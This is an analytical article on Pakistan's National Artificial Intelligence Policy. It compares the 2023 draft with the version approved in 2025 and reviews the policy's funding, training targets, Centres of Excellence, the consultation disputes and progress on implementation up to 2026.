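# Pakistan's National Artificial Intelligence Policy: the 2023 draft and the policy approved in 2025

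## What the May 2023 draft proposed

Pakistan's National Artificial Intelligence Policy is the federal government's plan for training people in AI, paying for research, opening shared computing centres and supervising how companies and public bodies use the technology. The Ministry of Information Technology & Telecommunication posted the first version, the *Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, online for public comment in May 2023. The federal cabinet approved a revised version on 30 July 2025.

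### The ministry, its fund and the force of a policy

The ministry (MoITT) is the cabinet-level department in charge of computing and telecommunications. It also oversees Ignite, the state technology fund that was to pay for much of what the 2023 draft proposed. Ignite is a non-profit company founded in November 2006. Its legal basis is Pakistan's 1996 telecommunications law, as reproduced in the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority's *PTA Act, 1996 Amended up to 2024* (2026). A 2006 amendment let the government create a Research and Development Fund from grants, loans and compulsory contributions from telecom licensees. The government may spend the money only on research and development in information and communication technology and on running the fund, and it must send audited accounts to the National Assembly every year.

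Ignite interprets research and development broadly, supporting start-ups, a network of incubators and the free online course platform DigiSkills.pk. Its money comes from fixed-line, mobile and data operators, according to Ignite's *About Us*. It is also fairly small, with actual spending of Rs1,403 million in 2022–23, according to the accounts in its *Business Plan 2024/28*. Of that, Rs703 million went to incubators and Rs53 million was listed under research and innovation.

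A cabinet policy sets a direction for ministries and the bodies under them. It is not a statute, so it cannot by itself create an offence, fine a company or give a citizen a right to enforce in court. Two cases about charities illustrate this limit. In the High Court of Sindh's *Marie Stopes Society V. Federation of Pakistan and others* (2021), a family-planning charity challenged a 2013 policy that required organisations to get government clearance to use foreign money. Government counsel could point to no law behind the policy, which had come from a cabinet committee, and the charity won. A new version of November 2022 had the full cabinet's approval, but in the Lahore High Court's *Human Rights Commission of Pakistan Versus Federation of Pakistan* (2024), the judge held that parliament had never authorised the cabinet to make such rules and that the policy "cannot be elevated to the status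 of law".

Neither case involved AI, but the same reasoning applies. The 2023 draft often uses the word "shall", but MoITT would also have needed an act of parliament to bind private companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster, which tracks AI rules by country, accordingly lists Pakistan's AI policy under principles and recommendations, separately from laws.

Pakistan already had several AI centres in 2023. *Pakistan*, by Golra and Khalid, describes two of them. The National Centre of Artificial Intelligence has its headquarters at the National University of Sciences and Technology in Islamabad and runs nine laboratories in six universities. The Sino-Pak Center for Artificial Intelligence works on subjects such as agriculture, robotics and medical applications. MoITT counted two more national efforts, a presidential teaching initiative and a Center for Artificial Intelligence and Computing.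 It complained that none of these served as a regional hub where a firm or a student from outside could find training, computing power and test facilities in one place. It counted two computing facilities built for AI in the whole country.

### Consultants, a survey and 15 targets

In the draft, MoITT thanked the accounting and consulting firm RSM Pakistan and GlowBug Technologies. The acknowledgements still call the document the policy of "2022", and the dates in its reference list run from June 2022 to April 2023, so the work evidently took about a year, starting before ChatGPT was released and finishing afterwards. The draft has a short part on generative AI, surrounded by material on sensors and data standards that looks much older.

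The evidence came largely from a survey that the ministry ran in 2022 among organisations in farming, health care, manufacturing, retail, IT, finance, universities and government. Of those who answered, 86% named poor access to data as a problem, 71% named bad data collection and 50% said that data were not standardised. Another problem, named by 57%, was a shortage of computing resources, which they saw as a barrier to training a workforce. The text of the annex gives neither the number of replies nor the ministry's method of choosing the organisations, so the percentages are hard to assess. They do explain why so many of the draft's measures concern pooling public data and buying machines.

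The draft's baseline for AI skills is unclear. MoITT cited the survey in the table of targets for the claim that under 10% of Pakistan's computing and IT workforce had AI skills. The annex gives the number of people in the IT sector with a working knowledge of AI as about 600,000. If both figures were right, Pakistan would have had more than six million IT workers.

MoITT grouped its measures under four pillars:

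- awareness and readiness, which covers training, education and research support
- market enablement, which covers the fund, the centres and computing
- a "progressive and trusted environment", which covers regulation and international partnerships
- transformation and evolution, which covers the adoption of AI in industry and government

The draft sets 15 numbered targets under its pillars, several of them split into parts, with deadlines between 2023 and 2028. By 2026, for example, it aims for 90% of Pakistanis with internet access to be aware of AI and for at least 50 civic and social projects to be built on AI.

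### Training a million people

The draft's largest numerical targets were for training. MoITT wanted a national programme to deliver 200,000 trainings a year for five years, each leading to an internationally recognised certificate. The state's distance-learning Virtual University, its vocational training commission and private partners would help run it. Courses would mix online and classroom teaching, with special provision for young women and people with disabilities. Parallel boot camps would produce 10,000 trainers. The target table lists the goal as one million people trained by 2027, which is slightly different from one million trainings because one person could take more than one course.

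The draft's training target was more plausible as a count of course completions than as a count of people able to do AI work. Ignite reports more than 3.06 million trainings through its DigiSkills.pk platform. The platform and a smaller coding programme that had not yet started together cost about Rs205 million in 2022–23. According to the draft's annex, university IT programmes produce 25,000 graduates a year, so the new scheme would have had to produce eight times as many trained people every year.

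MoITT justified the target of one million by a further aim, that Pakistan should supply at least 10% of the world's AI workforce. The draft contains no calculation for this. Its closest figure to a world total is a forecast of 97 million new jobs in AI-related fields by 2025, which the drafters took from a marketing company's blog. Filling 10% of those jobs would take nearly ten million people, and one million would fill only about 1%. When IT minister Syed Amin Ul Haque presented the draft, he promised AI training for 100,000 graduates over five years, a tenth of the draft's figure, according to the government's 24 May release, *Artificial Intelligence Is the Need of Hour* (Press Information Department, 2023).

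Three schemes were to carry people further than a short course:

- **Internships.** At least 20,000 paid placements a year, lasting three to six months, for people who already held a certificate in AI. An online test at the end would decide who received a further certificate.
- **Scholarships.** 3,000 a year for master's and doctoral students on open merit, with another 500 places for women and 100 for people with disabilities, and growth of about 5% a year.
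- **Loans.** At least 15,000 interest-free student loans a year from ordinary banks, with the interest paid from public funds.

MoITT planned to hire a consultant to write a school curriculum in algorithms, data science and AI for grades 6 to 12, with a first version due in six months. Civil servants would take a course on AI and the protection of personal data, partly to persuade them to open government data to companies and universities.

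### The National AI Fund

To pay for these measures, MoITT proposed a National AI Fund (NAIF). The ministry would direct Ignite to permanently set aside at least 30% of its money for AI. Within six months of the policy taking effect, the ministry would establish NAIF as a separate, autonomous organisation, and for the first two years the federal development budget would supply working capital. After that, NAIF would be funded by its share of Ignite's income and whatever else it could raise from foreign donors, co-investors and venture capital. Any money unspent at the end of the year would stay in the fund.

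A board of at most 11 members, drawn from industry, universities, Ignite's board and government, would run NAIF. The chief executive would come from industry and be hired on open merit, on terms the board would set with a recruitment consultant's help. An audit firm would check the accounts every year, and NAIF would have to publish the audit report. These are sensible safeguards for a body that hands out grants. But the board would be less independent than the draft's wording suggests, because its chair would be either the IT secretary (the ministry's top civil servant) or the Member IT (its senior IT official).

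The fund also had the strongest legal basis of any part of the draft. MoITT cited section 33D of the telecommunications act, which empowers the federal government to administer Ignite's fund. The same section limits spending to research and development. MoITT accepted that this limit applied to NAIF but did not explain how interest on student loans or a public awareness campaign would qualify.

Thirty per cent of Ignite's 2022–23 spending is about Rs421 million. The draft gives no total cost for its programmes, but it proposes at least 400 research projects at up to Rs1 million each and 200 papers and theses at up to Rs200,000 each, which together could reach Rs440 million. NAIF could afford these over several years, but it was also meant to pay for centres in at least seven cities, their computers and the training programmes they would run. The 30% was a minimum, and Ignite may have had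 reserves to draw on, since MoITT described its money as underused. Even so, the available money looks about an order of magnitude too small. Ignite's spending plan for 2024 to 2028 has no line for a transfer to NAIF.

### Centres of Excellence in two tiers

Almost every programme in the draft would be delivered through the Centres of Excellence in AI (CoE-AI), a new national network. Full centres would open in Islamabad, Karachi and Lahore by 2026, and smaller "auxiliary" centres in other cities by 2028. MoITT wanted the centres to support research that industry had asked for, help start-ups find investors, write curricula, run the short courses and internships, and lend out computing power. They would also help the future AI regulator with data standards and test environments, and carry out national projects in health, farming, weather forecasting, transport and municipal services.

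Each centre would be a public-private partnership, preferably in a business district. NAIF would fund it for up to five years, with a possible two-year extension, and it would have to be self-sustaining well before the end of that term. MoITT also required a "zero equity" model, which in start-up support normally means that an incubator takes no shares in the companies it helps. The centres could charge only a minimum fee for their services.

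Those rules are hard to reconcile. Without shares in its startups, an incubator loses its one chance of a large return, and a centre that charges minimum fees cannot easily cover the running costs of a computing facility. Research donors or industrial partners might have covered the shortfall, but MoITT did not secure commitments from any.

The timetable has a similar problem. The draft called for the main centres to have computing equipment by 2025, and for 150 academic institutions to be using it by then, but the deadline for setting up the centres was 2026.

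The draft also lists second-tier cities differently in two places. Hyderabad appears in the main text but not in the target table, while Multan and Gilgit appear only in the table. The main text introduces its list with "such as", so the difference could just be loose wording. But the two parts differ on other points too, as if different people had written them and nobody had reconciled the numbers.

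| Subject | Main text | Target table |
|---|---|---|
| Second-tier centres | Peshawar, Quetta, Faisalabad, Hyderabad | Peshawar, Quetta, Faisalabad, Multan, Gilgit |
| 10,000 trainers | Within three years | By 2027 |
| Research projects to support | At least 400 | At least 1,000 by 2026 |
| Patents | At least 400 a year | More than 2,000 by 2026 |
| AI awareness among public servants | All by 2025 | Grades 12 to 22 by 2026 |

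### A regulator inside a commission that did not exist

To oversee AI, MoITT proposed an AI Regulatory Directorate, to be set up by 2024 within the National Commission for Personal Data Protection (NCPDP). MoITT based the directorate's powers on a clause of a Personal Data Protection Act that would let the commission monitor new technology. The draft's target table describes the commission as "yet to be established". The annex lists the act among legislative measures Pakistan had already taken, but it was still a bill, so the directorate's deadline depended on a parliamentary vote that MoITT did not control. Parliament had still not passed the bill in July 2026, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Pakistan* (2026), an Oxford guide to AI in criminal justice.

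The directorate would decide which automated functions needed rules and write those rules after consulting the industries concerned. It would advise on AI agents that handle personal data, issue guidelines on fake content from generative AI, and set terms for data sharing that could become mandatory for government bodies. New algorithms would go through a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which firms test products under temporary or relaxed rules. MoITT wanted at least 20 companies to have used it by 2025. The directorate would also try to attract Pakistani AI talent back from abroad and encourage local businesses to adopt AI, which would give it a reason to be lenient with the firms it supervises.

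The clauses closest to individual rights are brief. One would give people the right to see and control the personal data they supply to an AI system. Another calls for a way to find the cause when an automated decision leads to an unwarranted outcome. MoITT also called for criteria to divide liability among individual users, the organisations "deploying the robots" and the manufacturers. That wording fits a factory machine better than a credit-scoring program or a chatbot, and the draft does not state how the division would work. It attaches no penalty or complaints procedure to any of these clauses. With no data protection law in place, they would have given a person harmed by an AI system no new grounds to sue.

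Under the draft, public institutions would have to "always offer data to CoE-AI", with copies on a state-run cloud. Start-ups and larger companies could use public data under the directorate's supervision. MoITT wrote that security protocols to replace names with codes "may be defined" first. The priority on sharing data quickly is understandable, given that 86% of the surveyed organisations had complained about access to data, but leaving the protocols optional is harder to defend.

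Under one of the clauses on data standards, the centres were to help Pakistan develop its own highly accurate computer vision for detecting people and objects, and to speed its spread to smaller cities. MoITT's reason was public safety. Police in the big cities were already using camera networks by then. The Blavatnik School of Government describes "Safe City" systems in Lahore, Karachi and Islamabad that combine street cameras with facial recognition and number-plate readers. The clause sets no limits on who may be tracked or how long footage may be kept, and it gives no one the job of checking the operators. In the part of the draft on regulation, though, MoITT warned of a growing danger to privacy from pattern recognition, which includes facial recognition.

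### Who would steer it

MoITT placed a steering committee at the top of the structure, with equal numbers of members from government, universities, industry and civil society. It would meet twice a year, guide the fund and judge progress. Four working groups, one for each pillar, would meet every three months and send recommendations to the committee, and a policy implementation cell inside the ministry would do the daily work. Outside evaluators might be hired on yearly contracts.

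Equal seats on the committee would have given civil society a real place, at least on paper. However, the IT secretary would have convened the committee and could also have chaired the board of NAIF. The secretary now chairs Ignite's board as well. One civil servant might therefore have headed the bodies that supplied the money (Ignite), spent it (NAIF) and judged the results (the committee).

Under the draft, MoITT "may" organise a comprehensive review every three years, and the steering committee "may" look at progress every six months. The Karachi lawyer Iqbal (2023), in *Pakistan's Draft National AI Policy*, praised the arrangement but wrote that the comprehensive review "will be conducted every three years".

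## Consultation, criticism and delay, 2023 to 2025

MoITT asked industry, universities and the public to comment on the draft by 16 June 2023, about a month after posting it. The news site ProPakistani reported on 19 May that the ministry was also inviting AI experts from industry and academia to join a policy committee that would run the consultation and finish the text.

Several of the main responses missed the June deadline. *Feedback National AI Policy DRF July 2023* (2023), from the Digital Rights Foundation, a women-led group that works on online freedoms, is dated 11 July, and the foreign investors' chamber OICCI (2023) announced its response on 22 September. This may not have mattered much, because the draft stayed open for comment on the ministry's website for more than a year. MoITT had initially allowed four weeks for comment, so a lawyer writing in Dawn's *Collecting dust* (2024)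 was wrong to complain that it had released the draft without any period of consultation. Four weeks was not long, though, for a plan covering schools, hospitals, farms and policing.

### Who would answer for the targets

In June 2023 an article in The Friday Times objected that the draft gave much of the work to universities and government without a "responsibility-accountability matrix", a table that ties each task to a body that must answer for it. The objection is correct, because the draft's table of 15 targets lists the current state, desired state and deadline for each but no lead body. The main text assigns tasks mostly to the Centres of Excellence and the AI directorate, neither of which existed yet. Responsibility for the 10,000 trainers, for example, fell to a centre that MoITT had not yet opened.

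The article also criticised the draft for ignoring existing regulators, and this criticism is mostly right. The draft mentions the telecom regulator once, as a channel for the awareness campaign, and the central bank only in connection with student loans. But it does commit the directorate to working with other regulators, and it says the Securities and Exchange Commission of Pakistan already runs a sandbox.

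The same author found the target of 2,000 patents by 2026 too silly to discuss. The annex to the draft makes the target look worse, because in it the Ministry of Information Technology & Telecommunication said that Pakistan's intellectual property office had no authority to handle AI patents, so inventors had to file most of them abroad.

*Decoding Pakistan's National AI Policy 2023*, published in July 2023 by the Islamabad Policy Research Institute (IPRI), a think tank, faults the draft for lacking explicit and measurable objectives. As worded, this criticism is wrong, since most of the draft's 15 targets have both a number and a date. The paper is also inconsistent, because a few pages later it answers "yes" to the question of whether the policy identifies indicators of success.

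A year later, a former member of the Planning Commission made a better version of the argument in a Friday Times article, *Pakistan's AI Aspirations*. The article accepted that the draft had numbers but objected that most of them count things money can buy, such as people trained and projects funded, and so would reward a ministry for spending quickly. Its alternatives included AI diagnostics within reach of every Pakistani in ten years and a 25% cut in agricultural waste. Nearly all the draft's targets do count things money can buy. The clearest exception is the aim of making 90% of internet users aware of AI, but MoITT did not define awareness.

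### Money and the private sector

Amir Jahangir runs Mishal Pakistan, a partner institute of the World Economic Forum. In *Policy Shortfalls* (2023), he accused MoITT of disregarding the private sector and tying the policy to the public development budget. The draft partly supports these criticisms. Under it, the development budget would back the National AI Fund for only the first two years, and companies would be partners in the centres, employers of interns and possible co-investors.

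Companies would have had little say in designing the schemes. MoITT and the new bodies it created would plan the internships, commission the curriculum and decide which projects to support. Jahangir wanted the government to move from controlling such schemes to enabling them. The former Planning Commission member added that development-budget money goes mostly to public organisations and universities, so a fund that relied on it would have struggled to help start-ups.

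Several critics doubted that Pakistan needed new centres. The 2023 article in The Friday Times proposed giving computing power to existing incubators and letting them compete for funding based on their record. The former Planning Commission member wanted MoITT to evaluate the national AI centre and the incubators first, and suggested that the incubators could recruit 30% of their start-ups from AI. IPRI favoured 5G-connected computing infrastructure over physical centres. The draft does not answer any of these criticisms well, because it offers no evaluation of the earlier programmes beyond remarks that they had performed well or were playing an essential role.

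IPRI's best-supported criticism was its doubt that Pakistan had the money, trained staff and infrastructure to carry out the plan. The gap between Ignite's spending and the programmes listed in the draft supports that doubt.

### The missing data law, seen from two sides

Journalists quickly noticed that MoITT had planned an AI regulator inside a data protection commission that did not exist. A Dawn commentary republished by Asia News Network, *Upcoming AI policy may turn out to be an exercise in futility* (2023), ridiculed the ministry for writing an AI policy while the data protection bill had been in draft since 2018.

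The Asia Internet Coalition, which represents large international internet companies, welcomed the AI policy in a 2023 letter to the IT minister but objected to its link with the data protection bill, Business Recorder reported. According to the draft's foreword, the policy "coherently interlaces" with the data protection act. If passed, the bill would have required companies to store "critical personal data" inside Pakistan, without defining the term, and regulators could have added new kinds of data to the category at any time. It would also have restricted decisions made entirely by machines.

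The coalition argued that if AI developers had to follow those rules, Pakistani companies would have less data to train on. It also argued that foreign companies could not train on Pakistani data, so their products would suit the country poorly. The coalition saw a tension in the draft, which calls for copies of public data on a state-run cloud but also for partnerships with international AI platforms to process such data.

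The coalition quoted the draft accurately, but the draft's local-hosting clause covers government data and requires only a copy, so most of the burden on private companies would have come from the bill. The coalition's remedy was also self-interested. It wanted parliament to drop any limit on automated decisions that would affect AI development. That limit was one of the few protections then proposed for people refused a loan or a job by an automated decision.

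ProPakistani's *Global Digital Media Giants “Deeply” Concerned With Pakistan’s AI Policy* (2023) quotes a second letter from the coalition, addressed to the prime minister. Despite the headline, the concerns in the quoted passage are about the data protection bill, an online safety bill and rules on cybercrime and unlawful content, so the passage is not evidence that the coalition took a harsher view of the AI draft.

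OICCI, whose members include more than 200 foreign investors, asked for a clear implementation plan and for measures on data privacy and security.

### Ethics and inclusion

According to the lawyer in Dawn, the Digital Rights Foundation demanded that the policy centre on human rights. IPRI also found too little detail on ethics. Both concerns are well founded. MoITT opened the draft's section on regulation by calling human rights, privacy and responsible AI "the trending issue worldwide". It asked for systems that respect human dignity and rights but included no way to enforce this.

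IPRI and the lawyer went further and complained that the draft neglected diversity and inclusion. This is too strong, because MoITT reserved scholarships for women and people with disabilities and planned special courses for both groups. These measures affect who gets trained but do little for a person whom a biased system treats unfairly. The draft addresses that problem only with general statements against discrimination.

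IPRI also suggested comparing the policy with other government actions, such as internet shutdowns. The draft does not mention shutdowns, even though its training and computing plans depend on internet access.

### Claims that the draft contradicts

Some of the published criticism does not match the text that MoITT posted.

| Critic | Claim | The draft's text |
|---|---|---|
| Jahangir | Farming gets too little attention | A section on farm supply chains, weather forecasts and soil sensors |
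| Jahangir | Connected devices get too little attention | Subsidised cloud services for such devices, and a long passage on their use in factories |
| Jahangir | 25,000 internships a year | At least 20,000 |
| Jahangir | The awareness campaign overlooks digital media | Print, broadcast, social media and the internet |
| The Friday Times | One million people trained by 2026 | By 2027 |
| IPRI | No mechanism for building a skilled workforce | Courses, trainers, internships, scholarships and loans |
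| IPRI | No attention to language barriers | Awareness material in regional languages and a translated school curriculum |
| IPRI | A National AI Coordination Council | A steering committee, four working groups and an implementation cell |

Some of these errors do not weaken the criticism. The Dawn commentator had read the farming section and thought it failed to address Pakistani farmers' lack of cold storage and efficient transport. Jahangir's complaint about internships is stronger with the correct number. By his figure, 150,000 Pakistanis turn 18 every month, so 20,000 places a year would cover about 1% of them.

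The IPRI paper also describes a council, a new National AI Centre and four categories of success indicators, none of which appear in the archived draft. It may describe a different version, since press reports from 2024 mention five pillars and the archived text has four. Either way, the paper is a poor guide to what MoITT published in May 2023.

### Missed dates

MoITT was due to finish the policy by December 2023, according to Dawn, but did not. On 26 July 2024 the planning minister, Ahsan Iqbal, told a government AI task force that the final draft would go to the cabinet in August, the news agency APP reported. He also told officials to complete the consultation as soon as possible.

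The cabinet made no decision in August. Late that month, ProPakistani's *IT Ministry Yet to Finalize National Artificial Intelligence Policy* cited unnamed sources who said that the text was still a draft and that consultation was "in the pipeline". The site published almost the same report in October, as *IT Ministry’s National AI Policy Still in Draft Phase*, and Business Recorder's *MoITT yet to finalise AI policy* repeated much of the wording on 12 January 2025. The three reports share so much text that they are closer to one source than three. They show that MoITT had announced no final text by January 2025, but they are weak evidence of how much work its committee had done.

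People who had sent comments heard little back. In August 2024, the former Planning Commission member, who had submitted feedback with colleagues, described an "uncomfortable silence". MoITT does not appear to have published a reply to the submissions.

### Critics on the drafting committee

The acknowledgements in the Ministry of IT and Telecom's *National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) list 13 seats on the committee that worked on the final version. Aneel Salman, who holds IPRI's chair in economic security, chaired the committee. He had written the institute's 2023 critique of the draft with the policy analyst Muhammad Asfand Yar. Jahangir, who had also published criticism of the draft, was a member.

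The other seats went to MoITT, the planning and foreign ministries, the Higher Education Commission, the software industry's association, researchers at four universities, the presidential AI teaching initiative and one person with no listed affiliation. One of the researchers, Yasar Ayaz, chaired the existing National Centre of Artificial Intelligence. His membership was somewhat at odds with the call for an independent evaluation of the national centres before the government paid for more.

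The approved policy has an AI Council, performance indicators and AI hubs, all of which IPRI had described in 2023 and the archived draft lacked. It also has a venture fund meant to draw private investors into AI start-ups, which fits Jahangir's complaint, and an action matrix that names lead bodies, which the first Friday Times article had called for. These similarities do not prove who proposed each feature. Other advice from the same two critics had no visible effect, since the policy kept the physical centres and the figure of 20,000 internships.

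### The final week and the dispute over consultation

On 23 July 2025 the IT minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, said that MoITT had finalised the policy after a year of consultations at home and abroad, according to APP. The next day UNESCO and the mobile operator Jazz held a discussion of the draft in Islamabad with people from business, government, civil society, universities and the media. Salman spoke there. United Nations Pakistan's *Media Update* (2025) said the results would feed into "ongoing consultations" on the policy.

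The cabinet approved the policy unanimously on 30 July, according to Dawn's *Federal cabinet approves National AI Policy 2025* (2025). If the text was already final on 23 July, the UNESCO event came too late to change it. But the event was part of a series, and earlier sessions may have had more influence.

In August 2025 the Digital Rights Foundation, in *National Artificial Intelligence Policy 2025*, accused MoITT of excluding civil society from the core consultation. It also complained that the policy did not disclose whom the ministry had consulted, how many consultations it had held or what it had done with the feedback.

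The closest thing to an official answer was *How AI Policy 2025 can shape a digital future for all* (Salman, 2025), which had appeared a few days after the cabinet's decision. Salman wrote that the policy "did not emerge from behind closed doors" and that civil society and the armed forces had both had people on the committee. The article named public bodies that had taken part, including the telecom and broadcasting regulators and the tax authority, and listed Jazz, OICCI, the mobile industry association GSMA, Google and UNESCO as outside reviewers.

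The evidence favours the foundation. The committee list includes no rights organisation and gives nobody a military post. Salman may have been counting think tanks as civil society, or Madiha Latif, whose affiliation is not listed, may have represented it. But the reviewers named in the article are companies, business associations and a UN agency. The original call in 2023 was also only for experts from industry and academia, to sit alongside government. Rights groups could send in comments, as the foundation did, but this gave them much less influence than helping to draft the policy would have.

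The approved policy's preamble refers to evidence from "more extensive consultations with the stakeholders", but MoITT copied that sentence from the May 2023 draft, which it had written before inviting any public comment.

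## Training targets, the AI fund and the centres since July 2025

The approved policy has six pillars, where the 2023 draft had four:

- AI innovation ecosystem, which covers the fund, the centres and money for start-ups
- awareness and readiness, which covers training, scholarships, research grants and patents
- secure AI ecosystem, which covers cybersecurity, privacy and human oversight
- transformation and evolution, which covers the adoption of AI in industry and government
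- AI infrastructure, which covers computing and shared data
- international partnerships and collaborations

The policy ends with the action matrix, a table of 26 targets with deadlines and lead bodies. Twenty-two of the deadlines fall in 2025 or 2026.

### Announced figures and approved figures

According to Business Recorder's same-day summary, the Prime Minister's Office statement announcing the policy promised one million AI professionals by 2030, along with 50,000 civic projects and 1,000 local AI products over five years. The policy that the Ministry of IT and Telecom published gives a different date for the training target and a different number of civic projects, and it doesn't mention the local AI products.

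| Subject | Announced on 30 July 2025 | Policy, main text | Policy, action matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| People trained | 1 million by 2030 | 200,000 a year | 1 million by 2027 |
| Civic projects | 50,000 in five years | No figure | 50 by 2026 |
| Local AI products | 1,000 in five years | No figure | No figure |
| Research projects | 1,000 | At least 400 a year | 1,000 by 2026 |
| Patents | No figure | 400 a year | 1,000 or 2,000 by 2026 |
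| Universities and institutes with computing access | No figure | At least 100 | 150 by 2025 or 2026 |

The Prime Minister's Office announced 50,000 civic projects, but the number in the matrix is 50. The larger figure may be a typing error. It may also come from the master plan that the office mentioned alongside the matrix, but 50,000 projects would need a budget, and the policy has none for them.

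Dawn listed 1,000 research projects and 1,000 products separately in its report of the announcement, so the products are probably not the matrix's 1,000 research initiatives under another name.

The Ministry of IT & Telecom (MoITT) was more careful on its own website, where *The Federal Cabinet has officially approved the Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy 2025* gives yearly figures for training, scholarships and internships that all match the policy, and leaves out the 50,000 projects and the 1,000 products. The announced figures still spread. Although the Digital Rights Foundation went through the policy clause by clause in August 2025, it opened its analysis with the million professionals by 2030 and "thousands of civic and local AI projects".

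The policy's figures are also inconsistent. At 400 patents a year, Pakistan would register about 600 between mid-2025 and the end of 2026, but the matrix lists a total of more than 2,000 in one column and 1,000 in another column of the same row. It also has two rows on computing access for 150 institutions, with different deadlines, and one is titled "Compute Access for 100 Institutions". The 2023 draft included both the 2,000 patents and the 150 institutions, so MoITT seems to have added new figures without deleting the old ones.

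### How long it takes to train a million people

At 200,000 people a year from mid-2025, a training programme would reach about 500,000 by the end of 2027 and one million in mid-2030. To reach one million by the matrix's deadline of 2027, it would have to train 400,000 a year from the day of the cabinet's decision. The 2027 date was nearly reasonable in the draft, because a five-year programme starting in May 2023 would have ended in 2028. MoITT then took two years to finish the policy but did not change the date. The Prime Minister's Office was therefore right to announce 2030 instead of the matrix's 2027.

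The matrix also limits the target to "new and existing IT graduates". The draft puts the number of new IT graduates at 25,000 a year, so one million equals 40 years of new graduates. The main text applies the target to "individuals", which is more realistic.

Officials have since described the target of training one million people in different ways. In February 2026, Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif announced a programme to train one million people who do not work in IT, according to Dawn's *PM pledges $1bn investment in AI sector by 2030* (2026). In November, the IT minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, spoke of one million young people, according to The Express Tribune's *'AI must not deepen inequality'* (2026). If these are all the same target, a shopkeeper's short course will count towards it as much as a programmer's certificate. If they are separate targets, the government has promised far more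 training than the policy sets out.

The target for doctorates has grown much faster. Sharif offered 1,000 fully funded PhD scholarships by 2030, and nine months later Khawaja promised at least 10,000 AI doctorates over five years. A doctorate takes several years, so most of those students would have to start almost immediately, and they would all need supervisors. The Geo News column *Growing Pakistan's AI ecosystem* (2026) argues that Pakistan has too few qualified AI teachers, because many of its best specialists work in industry or abroad and universities cannot match private salaries.

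The same shortage affects the plan for 10,000 trainers. Finding that many people who know enough to teach is harder than the teaching itself, since each trainer would have to teach only 20 people a year to reach 200,000.

The yearly rate implies about 280,000 people trained by December 2026, but MoITT does not appear to have published a count. In July 2026 Rana Mashhood Ahmad Khan, who chairs the Prime Minister's Youth Programme, still described the million trainees and 10,000 trainers as aims for 2030, according to Radio Pakistan's *‘Pakistan aims to train one million AI professionals by 2030’* (2026). He also named two schemes already running. One, with the Commonwealth Secretariat and Intel, teaches young people the basics of AI, ethics and project development. The other is a Stanford University programme for Pakistani research students. Radio Pakistan's report gives no enrolment figures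 for either. The action matrix lists the Centres of Excellence and the Virtual University, not the Youth Programme, as lead bodies for the training.

### An AI fund without its own board

MoITT kept the National AI Fund and its permanent share of at least 30% of Ignite's research and development fund. It dropped the draft's separate organisation, the board that was to run it and the requirement to publish a yearly audit. Instead, a National AI Fund Committee would oversee the spending. MoITT was to form the committee within two months of the policy taking effect, or by about the end of September 2025.

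The change has some merit. A committee is quicker and cheaper to set up than a new organisation, and a senior ministry official would have chaired the board proposed in the draft anyway. Ignite must also still send its audited accounts to the National Assembly, but accounts for the whole of Ignite would not necessarily show who had won AI grants, or why.

The Digital Rights Foundation objected that the policy leaves the committee's legal status, membership and decision-making undefined. It found no rules for selecting projects, paying out money, buying equipment or deciding who would own inventions made with public funds. It also warned that grants for solutions in the "national interest" could follow political preferences, because MoITT had not defined the phrase. These objections are correct, and the first is harder to excuse because the 2023 draft had specified a board, a chief executive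 and an audit. The AI Council is to give strategic direction on the fund's spending, but the fund still needs a procedure for choosing between applicants.

The fund would still be small. The approved policy keeps the draft's research grants, which would fund at least 400 projects and 200 theses and papers a year. At those minimum numbers, the grants could cost up to Rs440 million a year, slightly more than 30% of what Ignite spent in 2022–23.

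Many grants would be below the maximum, so the fund could probably afford the grants, but it could not afford much else as well. Under the policy, the fund also directly finances the centres, which are still meant to run the scholarships, the interest-free loans and 20,000 paid internships a year. Paying the interns even Rs10,000 a month for three months would add Rs600 million a year, unless employers paid them.

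MoITT also added two funds that were not in the draft:

- **The Innovation Fund.** The centres would use it to pay for AI projects on set themes, chosen through open calls, and to help with pilots and testing. It may not be a separate fund at all, because the same three clauses appear once under the National AI Fund and again under their own heading.
- **The Venture Fund.** This would invest in start-ups that have used up their first outside money, known as seed funding, and need more to grow. MoITT would add advice, management support and incentives for private investors.

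The policy sets no size and no clear source of money for either fund. Ignite could pay for pilots, but the law limits its fund to research and development, so it would be a doubtful source of growth capital for companies. In November 2026 Khawaja described a different arrangement, a "fund of funds" backed by the World Bank and other partners. Such a fund normally puts money into private investment funds, which then choose which start-ups to back.

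The matrix gives Ignite until 2026 to set up the National AI Fund. In July 2026, Khan listed creating the fund among the aims for 2030. The government described its AI work to the Senate on 27 October, but Radio Pakistan's *Govt implementing national AI ecosystem, Senate informed* (2026) mentions neither the fund nor its committee. A short news item could have left them out, but together with Khan's remarks, their absence suggests that the fund did not yet exist.

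### Seven centres and a computing network

The approved policy places the main Centres of Excellence in Islamabad, Karachi and Lahore, with auxiliary centres in Peshawar, Quetta, Faisalabad and Hyderabad. Their duties are much the same as in the draft. MoITT removed the conflicting rules that the centres must take no shares in start-ups and must become self-sustaining. The change is an improvement, but it leaves the centres dependent on a fund that is too small for them.

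The centres are the lead body, alone or with others, for 11 of the 26 targets in the action matrix, including the target to establish the centres. They are the only lead body for seven of the 11. The matrix gives critics the accountability table they had asked for, but nobody is accountable for those seven targets until a centre opens. MoITT also kept the draft's timing error, with computing access for 150 institutions due a year before the centres.

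MoITT added a nationwide network of "AI Hubs" to serve regional needs and connect universities with industry. The centres are already assigned both tasks, and the policy does not explain how a hub differs from a centre. The Geo News column warns against spreading scarce experts over dozens of institutions and recommends a few national institutes, chosen by international peer review. Seven centres would be fewer than that, but adding the hubs and the existing national AI centre's laboratories would bring the total closer to dozens.

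By July 2026 the new centres were still only planned. According to Radio Pakistan's *Govt to establish new excellence centres to promote AI* (2026), the planning minister, Ahsan Iqbal, said the government was about to set up centres of excellence for AI, cybersecurity and industrial development. The new centres he named were for quantum computing, nanotechnology and manufacturing, and the only AI centre he named was the existing one at the National University of Sciences and Technology, which he dated to 2016–17.

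MoITT wants a national "compute grid" that would link publicly supported centres, equipped with the specialised chips (GPUs) used to train and run AI models, to private data centres that sell computing time. MoITT would also upgrade state data centres, pool public datasets and open a shared library of AI models by 2027. The policy does not specify the number of chips, the amount of electricity or the cost for any of these plans.

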